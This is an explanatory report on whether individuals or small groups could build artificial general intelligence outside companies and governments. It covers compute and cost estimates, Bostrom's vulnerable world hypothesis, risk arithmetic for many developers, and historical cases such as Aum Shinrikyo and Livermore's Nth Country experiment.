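# Non-state development of artificial general intelligence and the limits of oversight

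## What does it mean to build general AI outside companies and governments?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as a skilled human. Several of the largest technology companies have said that they intend to build it. Non-state development would mean that a person or small group builds AGI without the backing of a government or a large company. This possibility matters for public policy because the people who design oversight of advanced AI mostly assume that its developers are few, rich and easy to find. Whether they are right depends partly on what a small group could do with the hardware and knowledge within its reach, and partly on whether anyone would notice the group's work.

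### What counts as AGI

Some definitions of AGI set a much higher bar than others. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, asks only for a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people typically can. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) quotes both. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes testing for them with the cognitive test batteries psychologists give to people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also compares systems with human cognition. It builds on Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, a 2023 framework that grades systems by how capable and how general they are.

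Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, objects that there is no "human level" to reach. People differ enormously at any given task, and an AI can be far above us at one thing and far below at another. Aguirre's own scale starts, for general-purpose systems, at roughly average human performance, where the essay already places Anthropic's Claude 3.5, a model from 2024. At the top is "full" AGI, which would do essentially all cognitive work at or above the level of the best experts, something no single human can do. (The essay also mentions leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a different test altogether: AGI is AI that brings in $100 billion.)

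Whether a small group could have AGI depends largely on the threshold used to define it. Anyone who downloads a good model already has AGI by Aguirre's lowest threshold, but nobody, including the large companies, has it by his highest.

### How developers make a model, and what it takes to run one

Almost every leading AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections of varying strength. Each strength is a number called a weight, and a large model has billions or trillions of them. A training program sets the weights automatically. It gives the network an example, scores the output, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

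The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build these systems. In the first stage, pretraining, a network learns to predict text, and often images and sound, from an immense collection of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting "base model" has absorbed a lot of information but is not yet much use as an assistant. In post-training, developers refine it on chosen examples and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Sometimes human raters judge the outputs, but for mathematics and computer code an automatic check of the answer is enough. During 2025, a growing share of capability gains came from post-training and from letting models work longer on each question, whereas earlier gains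 had come mostly from bigger pretraining runs.

Training a model and using the finished model, which is called inference, both require compute, a word that covers the processing work and the chips that do it. The work is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Aguirre estimates that training leading models took about $10^{25}$ to $10^{26}$ FLOP as of early 2025. A single Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, performs around $10^{15}$ operations a second at best, so it would need $10^{10}$ seconds, or more than three hundred years, for the smaller of those training runs. Ten thousand chips at full speed would finish in twelve days, but several weeks is more realistic because real chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

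Running the model takes far less computing power than training it, because training repeats inference over trillions of words and corrects the weights at every step. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) contrasts the 10,000 or 100,000 chips needed to train a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) with the single cluster of a few chips needed to run it. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive from an electronics shop.

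Newer "reasoning" models are harder for small groups to run because they write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and every step uses compute. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3, an early model of this kind, probably used $10^{21}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOP on each question of a puzzle test called ARC-AGI. A single H100 would need at least eleven days to do that much computation for one puzzle, which a competent person can solve in a minute or two at most. So a small group that holds a frontier model's weights can run the model, but perhaps not at the speed, or in the thousands of copies, needed to seriously rival a company's.

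Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone download, run and modify these open-weight models. (Open-source is a looser term that, strictly, also covers the code and sometimes the data.) Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, stresses that publication is irreversible. The owner of a closed model can tighten its filters, monitor how customers use it, cut off a customer's access or shut the model down. None of these measures works on a copy that someone else has downloaded, and that person can also train the safety behaviour out of it.

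In December 2026 the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, and the leading laboratories have stronger unreleased ones. Models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that make them. The best open-weight models are Chinese. They are six months to a year behind, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that Zhang cites. All these models come from companies with very large budgets, and none from hobbyists or volunteer collectives.

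### Who might try

Small groups have been trying to build AGI for a long time. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 active AGI projects through journals, websites, a start-up database and the code-sharing site GitHub. Thirty were small, with about five full-time staff or fewer, and only four were large. Seven were not affiliated with any institution, and the smallest project appeared to be one person's side project.

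The survey predates ChatGPT and left out deep-learning work unless the developers said they were pursuing AGI, so it is a poor guide to who might succeed now. It is more useful for seeing how easily small projects escape notice. The 2020 search found 39 projects that a 2017 survey had not listed. Of these, 24 were already active in 2017, and 25 were small. Six had no public presence in 2017 that a searcher could have found. Fitzgerald and her co-authors therefore treat their count of 72 projects as a lower bound.

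Zhang proposes six attributes for describing someone who might misuse a released model: technical skill, knowledge of the relevant field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang has weapons and cyberattacks in mind, but the list also applies fairly well to people building general AI independently. Few of them are likely to have all six, since a hobbyist may have skill and time but no money, and a criminal gang may have money and servers but nobody who can train a model.

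Hobbyists who try to build general AI mostly want to see whether it can be done. The survey includes He4o, a Chinese project on GitHub with a single named leader.

Small start-ups want a product, and investors give them more money to spend. Featherless AI, a company that hosts open models, raised $20 million in April 2026. Its chief executive, Eugene Cheah, regards AGI as a problem of architecture and wants to build smaller systems, according to The Next Web's *How small can we go?*. Commercial pressure can pull a small firm away from AGI. Voss writes in *The Secret is Out* that his company had an AGI prototype around 2019, turned to call-centre software to make money, and returned to AGI only later. Much richer start-ups, such as Thinking Machines and Ilya Sutskever's SSI, have famous founders and billions of dollars, so they hardly count as small groups here. The forecasting firm FutureSearch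 doubts that even they can compete, given that Google, Meta and xAI struggle to keep up with the leaders.

Open-source collectives have many contributors and little central control. Ben Goertzel, listed in the survey as the leader of the open-source project OpenCog, is now recruiting for a new network. He argues in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* that scaling alone will not achieve such projects' goals, and that governments will want AGI they can verify.

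Ideological groups are harder to classify because their goals can vary widely. Five projects in the survey stated transhumanist goals, meaning that they wanted AGI to benefit enhanced or artificial beings, which doesn't imply violence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers who might break an international ban on advanced AI research, and includes "rogue academics and less-resourced researchers" who may act from conviction. Scher expects them to progress slowly or through a new approach, if at all. Other people with strong convictions would want AGI as a weapon.

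Criminals seem to have the weakest reason to build general AI. They want money, and a tool that already works will usually get it for them sooner than a research project that may fail.

### Malice and carelessness

A developer with good aims can still cause a disaster. *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) distinguishes "terror", where someone causes a catastrophe deliberately, from "error", where someone causes one by accident. Probably few people would cause one deliberately. *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) points out that most terrorists want something that requires the world to carry on. The Irish Republican Army, for example, could not reclaim Northern Ireland by ending humanity. The exceptions include apocalyptic sects, extremists who think the biosphere would be better off without us, people who want to kill as many others as possible, and some negative utilitarians, who hold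 that the only moral aim is to reduce suffering.

The group that could cause a catastrophe by accident is larger by construction. Anyone who might do it on purpose might also do it by mistake, as *Error and Terror* observes, and so might everyone else with access to the same technology. Torres illustrates the danger with 500 people who each have a doomsday button and a 1 percent chance per decade of pressing it by accident. The chance that at least one of them does so within the decade is

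$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.99.$$

With fifty people the chance would be about 39 percent, and with five about 5 percent. Torres made up the 1 percent figure for the example, and the formula assumes that the accidents are independent and that a single press is enough. Most small AGI projects will never produce anything dangerous, so the calculation applies only to those that succeed, and nobody knows how many that would be. Still, it shows why the number of capable developers matters even if all of them mean well.

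The limited evidence on small developers' attention to safety is not encouraging. Of the 72 projects in the 2020 survey, 18 had dedicated safety efforts, 12 acknowledged the issue without working on it, and four dismissed it. The surveyors found no public position for the remaining 38, though some of them may have been careful in private.

Malicious and careless developers call for different responses. A voluntary code will not stop someone who means harm, so governments need investigators, penalties, and control over who gets the chips and the model weights. Intelligence agencies are poorly suited to reaching a careless developer, such as a hobbyist who has not read the safety literature. That person might well accept advice, free safety tools or an outside review, and could face liability for damage. Vetting people for good intentions does not help much with accidents because, according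 to Torres, there is no apparent link between moral character and avoiding error.

Some measures can reduce one risk while increasing another. Research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend, should lower the risk of accidents. But the same techniques would also help a designer with bad intentions, and *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats this as a real trade-off.

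### Building AGI and misusing a tool

Building AGI means adding capabilities that existing models lack. Someone who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model and uses it to write malware can do serious damage, but they haven't made the model more capable. Zhang's taxonomy is meant for this kind of misuse. Governments need to know what released models can already do to assess the risk of misuse, and what a small group could add to assess the risk of someone building AGI independently.

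The distinction between AGI built inside and outside companies and governments would be less clear if a company released an AGI or had one stolen, because small groups would then have AGI without having built it. *Misalignment or misuse?* distinguishes users, who might misuse an existing AGI, from designers, who can shape a system to their own purposes. It puts anyone with stolen weights effectively in the designer's position, and the same would be true of anyone with published weights.

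For those who do set out to build, there are four main routes:

- Training from scratch: the group gathers its own data and chips and repeats what the large companies do.
- Starting from a released model: the group downloads open weights, for which somebody else has already paid the pretraining bill, and adds capability through further training or through software around the model.
- Pooling computers: many participants link their machines over the ordinary internet and train one model together, which is known as decentralised training.
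- Finding a cheaper design: somebody discovers a method that needs so little compute that a small group's own hardware is enough.

A group could combine these approaches, for instance by continuing to train a released model on pooled machines. Searching for a more efficient design takes the least equipment to start. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations in two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers developed around half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Eight H100s are more than an ordinary consumer owns, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. However, many ideas that do well in small experiments stop working in large ones, so a group that found a promising design on eight chips might still need many more to learn whether it was any good.

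## Why would many small developers be harder to control than a few large ones?

A few large companies could also cause a disaster with AGI, so concern about small developers in particular needs a separate argument. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a philosophy paper about technology in general, provides most of it. Asya Bergal's *AGI in a vulnerable world* (2020), a short post for the research group AI Impacts, describes how a similar situation might arise with AGI.

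### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful to some degree). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the lack of a black ball so far to luck rather than wise policy, and notes that a technology cannot be un-invented once it has been drawn.

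His main example is a world of "easy nukes". Real nuclear weapons need material that is very hard to produce. Suppose instead that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough to make one. Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the government closed the physics departments, the physicists would speculate about the reason, and some would guess correctly. Scientists abroad would make the discovery on their own. Nobody could get rid of all the glass, metal and batteries either. Before long, people would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what would happen.

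The material needed to make nuclear weapons has stayed scarce. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows, no non-state group has ever had one.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three parts:

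- Limited preventive policing: states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everybody condemns.
- Limited global governance: no reliable mechanism gets states to cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motives: many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

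Small groups can become a problem even when destruction isn't very easy. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people who work for a year to make one small nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive in that world. If the same five people could instead make something that kills billions, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years, because only one group would have to succeed. Many of the AGI projects in the 2020 survey also had about five people.

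When only a few developers are racing to build superintelligent AI, governments at least know whom to talk to, and it could help a lot if two or three of the developers changed their minds. Bostrom still does not think that a small number of actors is safe, because a few powerful ones can face strong incentives to do something terrible. He gives such a race as a possible case, since the leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to somebody more reckless.

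Halving the apocalyptic residual would help much less with easy nukes. Bostrom estimates that it would cut the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows whether ending civilisation with a black-ball technology would take one malicious person or thousands. If the number needed could lie anywhere across three to six orders of magnitude, a factor of two covers only 0.3 of one order, or 5 to 10 percent of the range.

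The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post about the paper, he writes that he has yet to see a data series in which small groups become more destructive with guns, bombs, germs or hacking. He also worries that unlikely, extreme cases are a bad guide to policy. The lack of a trend doesn't refute the hypothesis, since a black ball could arrive without one, but it leaves the hypothesis resting on imagined cases. Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The answer matters because his general remedy includes very intrusive surveillance of individuals.

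### Unsafe AGI before safe AGI

Bergal considers a future in which a very large number of people can build dangerous AGI before anyone can build a safe one. She thinks this is particularly likely if:

- safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI;
- software, rather than compute, is what holds AI progress back;
- the compute available to individuals grows quickly, and unsafe AGI is more of a straightforward extension of existing techniques than safe AGI is;
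- organisations cannot keep software secret for long, because their security is poor or because some people will go as far as extortion to get it.

If making AGI safe takes extra work, there may be a period when people know how to build only unsafe AGI. Cheap hardware and leaked software would let more people build it then.

Bergal was extrapolating from machine learning in 2020, when large organisations made most of the progress but smaller teams were close behind and could reproduce impressive results with far fewer resources. Researchers expected one another to publish, and a company that stopped publishing risked losing recruits. The condition about software now looks doubtful for anyone training a leading model from scratch, but more plausible for a group that starts from released weights.

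In a related scenario, somebody builds safe AGI first, but it can't protect people from unsafe AGI that others build soon afterwards. A careful developer must therefore both finish first and use the head start to build working defences or stop everybody else.

An AGI that is "safe" in the sense of being perfectly obedient could still do enormous damage if it obeyed a doomsday cult, as Nielsen (2024) points out in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*. In Nielsen's view, the danger depends on how much power a system confers, whether or not a person is in charge of it. On this view, solving Bergal's problem by making safe AGI easy to build would prevent many accidents but still give malicious builders what they want.

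One reader of the post raised a different doubt in a reply to Bergal. The reader argued that a couple of people will be able to build AGI before many can, and that one of them probably will, making the world much better or much worse before many others are able to. The reader allowed that the method could still reach many people at once if a huge stock of suitable hardware already existed when somebody discovered it, or if governments restricted AGI research successfully for a while and then failed. The second exception is a problem for anyone who favours a ban, since hardware would keep getting cheaper unless the ban covered that too.

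Another reader thought that the first AGI might not have so much influence. He imagined one AGI that costs $10 billion to deploy, a hundred slightly weaker systems at $100 million each, and a million still weaker ones at $10,000 each. Each tier costs $10 billion in total, and the weaker systems together are more powerful than the best one. He added that this reasoning can fail if the best system is cheap to copy, in which case it matters most who gets to use the copies.

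### Five developers or ten thousand

Torres's calculation for doomsday buttons can also be used to compare a few large developers with many small ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five large developers each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 4.9 percent. With ten thousand small developers at 0.01 percent each, the chance is $1 - 0.9999^{10000}$, or about 63 percent. Each small developer is a hundred times safer than a large one, but there are two thousand times as many of them. To bring the total down to 4.9 percent, each small developer would need a yearly chance of about one in 200,000.

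Oversight is harder when there are many developers. If every developer broke the rules, a regulator that catches 99 out of every 100 rule-breakers would probably catch all of five large developers, but would miss about a hundred of ten thousand small ones.

One reader who replied to Bergal applied similar arithmetic to the decision to build at all. If laws and fear of the consequences limit each person able to build unaligned AGI to a 1 in 100 chance of doing so, somebody will build it at around the point where a hundred people can. Another reader doubted that people would be so restrained. He had talked to two people who considered building AGI an important goal, and one said he was prepared to "walk over bodies" to do it. The reader granted that the two were probably not representative.

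Bostrom states the general rule that when many actors each have some independent chance of taking an action, the chance that at least one of them takes it approaches certainty as their number grows. This holds only if later developers are not much less likely to take it than earlier ones. If the first developer had a 1 percent chance and each new one had half the chance of the one before, even an unlimited number of developers would have a combined chance of less than 2 percent. Reality could be roughly like this if only the best few groups can build anything that works.

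The rule also applies to well-meaning people. Bostrom and others call one version of it the unilateralist's curse, in which people who share a goal judge the evidence differently and the one who most overestimates the benefit of acting goes ahead. If enough people can publish a dangerous design, one of them will probably decide that publishing is for the best.

Independence is a strong assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. Suppose all ten thousand developers start from the same released model, and their only risk is a hidden flaw that would make every copy fail in the same year. If the chance of such a flaw is 0.01 percent, the chance of any disaster is also 0.01 percent, instead of 63 percent, but the flaw would cause ten thousand disasters at once.

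Small developers' risks are also correlated, because we don't know whether any of them can build something dangerous. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that none of them can, and a 10 percent chance that they can, in which case each has a 0.1 percent risk of causing a disaster in a given year. Each developer's overall yearly risk is still 0.01 percent, but the chance of a disaster in the first year is about 10 percent. The cumulative chance barely rises in later years, because in the other 90 percent of cases there is no danger. I think this is closer to the real situation than 63 percent, at least in structure.

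Developers also affect one another. A race can push all of them to take less care, and a disaster caused by one might frighten governments into stopping the rest.

With ten thousand developers, most of the risk would come from carelessness rather than malice, unless AGI attracts people with unusual motives. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. At exactly one in a million, the chance that ten thousand randomly chosen developers would include even one such person is about 1 percent.

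### A cult with money and a motive

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, wanted to cause mass death and had a great deal of money. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse and later decided that the group should hasten it. According to the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), the group's net worth grew from about $4.3 million in 1989 to more than $1 billion in 1995. By then it had some 10,000 members in Japan.

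*Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), from a project led by former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, reconstructs Aum's weapons programmes from interviews and correspondence with its former leaders. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek's summary of the findings, calls the biological programme the most extensive uncovered outside a state. Aum spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons and built its own production facilities. Its biological attacks, which began in 1990, apparently harmed nobody, but it killed people with the nerve agent sarin on several occasions, including in the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

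Aum's biological programme failed despite adequate funding. The man in charge had studied veterinary medicine and virology but lacked practical skill in working with bacteria. Such skill, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down, is called tacit knowledge. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig says that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas someone with the right training can make chemical weapons by following a recipe.

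Aum was also badly run. It lost interest in projects quickly and gave little thought to technical difficulties, so a more patient group with the same money might have got further. In a line that CNAS quotes, Danzig and his co-authors compare the situation to Russian roulette, in which many chambers are harmless but some are loaded.

Aum escaped notice even though it was neither small nor especially careful. Neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings, and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Aum had gained legal recognition as a religion in 1989, and Japanese officials were very reluctant to investigate religions. American agencies were watching states, and none had seen Aum as dangerous. A counterterrorism officer told staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the group was not "on anybody's radar screen".

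Yet ordinary policing once stopped Aum's weapons programme by accident. In 1990 police arrested three of the group's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing about the weapons. Bleek reports that Aum took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It did not resume the biological work until 1992.

It is hard to estimate from one case how often a group like this will appear. One participant in the forum discussion *Malicious non-state actors and AI safety* argues that hardly anyone can want to cause as much suffering as possible, because people with that aim would already have more effective options than a mass shooting, and they don't use them. The original poster answers that individuals have almost never had the means to do damage on a world scale, so history offers little evidence about who would use them. Aum is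 some evidence for the poster's view, although only about a dozen members of its inner circle personally carried out the crimes. Many others who helped probably didn't know what they were helping with.

### Three physicists and a library

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) describes how an American weapons laboratory tested whether a few good physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons could design one from unclassified sources. They had no motive to build a weapon and no material for one. The laboratory, at Livermore in California, started in 1964 with two recent PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn later left. The physicists could communicate with their oversight committee only in writing, so that nobody's raised eyebrows would give them a hint.

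By the end of 1966, after about three person-years of work, they had a finished design. National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records of the experiment, reports that a veteran weapons designer eventually told Dobson the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

So secrecy about the design had lasted little more than twenty years. The physicists had a large published literature on related subjects and, unlike the wartime scientists, they knew that a bomb could work. People trying to build advanced AI today have a similar advantage, because they can see that capable models already work.

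The experiment's implications for tacit knowledge are less clear. The three managed without advice from experienced designers, but they had access to the laboratory's computers. They were also in the top quartile of American physics PhDs, and the same veteran doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded. They never had to build what they had designed, which would have required practical skills that a paper design does not.

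Above all, they had no plutonium. The experiment's report put the typical cost of a plant to produce it at about $60 million, plus some $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. The National Security Archive still considers access to such material the greatest barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

### Where software differs

Compute is AI's closest equivalent to plutonium. The comparison works best for training from scratch, which takes a large number of specialised chips that are expensive and hard to hide. But chips also have many legitimate uses, and ordinary computers are everywhere. If somebody found a design for AGI that ran on a few ordinary computers, the situation would be more like the thought experiment in which Szilard discovers that a nuclear bomb can be made from glass, metal and a battery.

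A bigger difference is that AI models can be copied. Someone who steals a bomb design still needs plutonium, but a copy of a model's weights contains the result of the whole training run. The new owner can do without much of the tacit knowledge that went into the training, but still needs chips to run the model and skill to improve it.

Software is easier to test, too. Aum went on using biological weapons that didn't work, and Dobson and Selden had to wait for their final briefing to learn whether their design was good. A programmer can often test a change in private, find out within minutes whether it helped, and try again. Current AI models can also supply some of the skill a small developer lacks. Nielsen expects superintelligent AI to speed up the discovery of "recipes for ruin", his term for cheap, simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage.

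Quick tests help less with safety, because a system can pass every test its developer thinks of and still behave dangerously later. Aum's incompetence with bacteria protected the public, but a group skilled enough to build AGI and not skilled enough to control it could cause a catastrophe by accident.

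## What does it take to build a leading AI system today?

A group that wants to train a leading model from scratch needs chips, electricity, data, skilled staff and a lot of money. It also needs far more computing power than the final training run uses, because researchers have to run experiments to find out which methods work.

### Chips, power and money

AI chips vary in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, each being the amount of hardware needed to match one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres hold about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million at the end of 2025. Anthropic almost certainly had far fewer than OpenAI. Supply has grown quickly since then. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the chipmaker Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPUs that Google uses, equivalent to 2 million H100s. AI chips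 cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so even ten thousand of them, a modest number for a frontier training run, cost hundreds of millions.

Electricity is no obstacle to a very small cluster. A server with eight H100s draws about ten kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. Ten thousand H100s need more than ten megawatts, which requires an industrial grid connection. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, about the average consumption of one and a half million American homes. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to run.

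Epoch AI estimates that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The quarterly estimate exceeds the company's own figure of $8.945 billion for the first six months of 2026, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). At the third-quarter rate, the $20 million that Featherless AI raised in April would cover Anthropic's compute and infrastructure for between four and five hours.

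Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter, which it blames mainly on $5 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments. The company says in its share prospectus that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It has therefore committed itself to about $895 billion of future spending, most of it on compute and infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). A small group that rents chips by the hour cannot get multi-year terms like these.

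A group with no product cannot borrow like Anthropic, because it has no future sales to offer lenders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total the company has raised at $141 billion. Epoch AI also traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centres. Lenders agreed to much of that debt before the company's revenue rose sharply in 2026, betting on future sales.

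These sums overstate what a small group would have to spend, since much of the companies' compute goes to answering customers' questions. The cost of one training run is a fairer comparison. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour and runs at 40 percent of its top speed, a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP would cost about $21 million. That run would be at the low end for leading models in early 2025, and a start-up might well raise the money for it. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute the leading models of late 2026 took, but $10^{27}$ FLOP would fit the long-run trend. At the same rates, a run of that size would cost about $2 billion and would take about ten thousand years on eight H100s.

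Private hardware has also become more expensive, because data centres are competing with everyone else for memory chips. The market researcher IDC estimates that AI orders and supply agreements now take about half of the available memory capacity, and it expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29 percent in 2026 and PC shipments to fall about 14 percent (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, December 2026). Epoch AI found that the fast memory in AI chips accounts for 63 percent of their component costs, up from 52 percent in early 2024. Higher memory prices hurt small groups in particular, because running one of the top open models privately requires memory for about a terabyte of weights.

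### Data and staff

Text for pretraining is probably the easiest ingredient to get. The nonprofit Common Crawl gives away copies of billions of web pages. Good post-training data is harder to get because it includes worked examples from skilled people and large sets of practice problems with reliable automatic marking, and companies keep most of theirs private. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists a shortage of high-quality data among the possible limits on AI progress. It also cites research attributing most algorithmic progress to getting more out of the same data, which would make a shortage less limiting.

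Leading developers employ few people for the money they spend. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that annual revenue per employee was roughly $14 million at Anthropic and $6.5 million at OpenAI. With revenues in the tens of billions, that implies a few thousand staff each. A group of five cannot match that workforce, but it matters a good deal whether the companies lead because of their staff's knowledge or their hardware.

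### How much of the lead comes from compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They then fitted this regression:

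$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is a model's score, corrected for guessing, and $c_i$ is its training compute. The term $\delta_t$ depends only on when the model came out, so it captures methods that the whole field shares. The term $\nu_j$ depends on the developer and captures its "secret sauce", which could be better data, better engineering or anything else it does consistently well. The remainder, $\varepsilon_i$, is specific to the individual model.

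The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which stops the formula from predicting scores above 100 percent.

The estimate of $\beta_c$ is 0.79, so ten times the compute raises the log-odds by 0.79. A model that scored 30 percent would score about 49 percent with ten times the compute and everything else unchanged.

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32 percent of the variation in scores and the developer about 14 percent, while almost half is specific to the individual model. At the frontier, however, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance to compute, based on splitting the top model's predicted log-odds into components. Compute's share rose from 77 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, to 88 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last. Between these two models, training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while shared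 progress in methods was worth only a factor of 7.5.

Differences in efficiency matter much more among smaller models. Some developers would have needed 61 times as much compute as others to get the same results. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, so companies don't seem to know in advance how well a model will turn out. The compute needed for a score of 15 percent fell 50-fold over the period among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included.

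This is less encouraging for small groups than it sounds. In the regression, every major developer has a higher estimated efficiency than small developers, who are the baseline, although the estimates for DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too noisy to rule out no advantage. Some of the reduction in compute also depends on models that someone else has already trained. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the small model at the end of the 50-fold fall, by cutting down a larger model and retraining it, and the compute figure appears to cover only the retraining. Most of the 809 models are likewise versions of 211 base models.

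Eight H100s running for a year at 40 percent of top speed perform about $10^{23}$ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of a $10^{27}$ FLOP training run. A 61-fold gain in efficiency would still leave the group short by a factor of more than 150, and the companies could use the same methods.

The study has weaknesses as a guide to late 2026. Its compute figures for large proprietary models are one website's guesses, though compute remains the main driver when those models are dropped. More seriously, the sample leaves out reasoning models. When the researchers added the ten they had excluded, frontier progress depended somewhat less on scale. A regression on existing models also cannot be used to predict what a design nobody has trained would need.

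### Why experiments cost more than the final run suggests

Developers run many experiments to build a model, and most of them leave no trace in the finished version. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), the analysis Scher cites, estimates the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

Some of the most important innovations took very little computation. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 could repeat them in little more than a day. Other innovations need many chips but hardly any computation. Tests of ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training across many chips, took a negligible number of operations but used hardware equal to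 about 50 H100s.

Among innovations that took a significant amount of compute to develop, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year. The computing power that a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of developing one of these innovations roughly doubled annually. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take about $10^{24}$ FLOP and a thousand H100s. At $3 an hour per chip, that is about $2 million of chip time.

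These figures count only what researchers reported in the paper that introduced each successful idea. They leave out failures, earlier work the idea built on, and most of the later tests at larger scale. If, for illustration, nine out of ten ideas failed and each failure took as many resources as a success, each success would really have taken ten times its published figure. The figures also exclude the companies' private innovations and everything in post-training.

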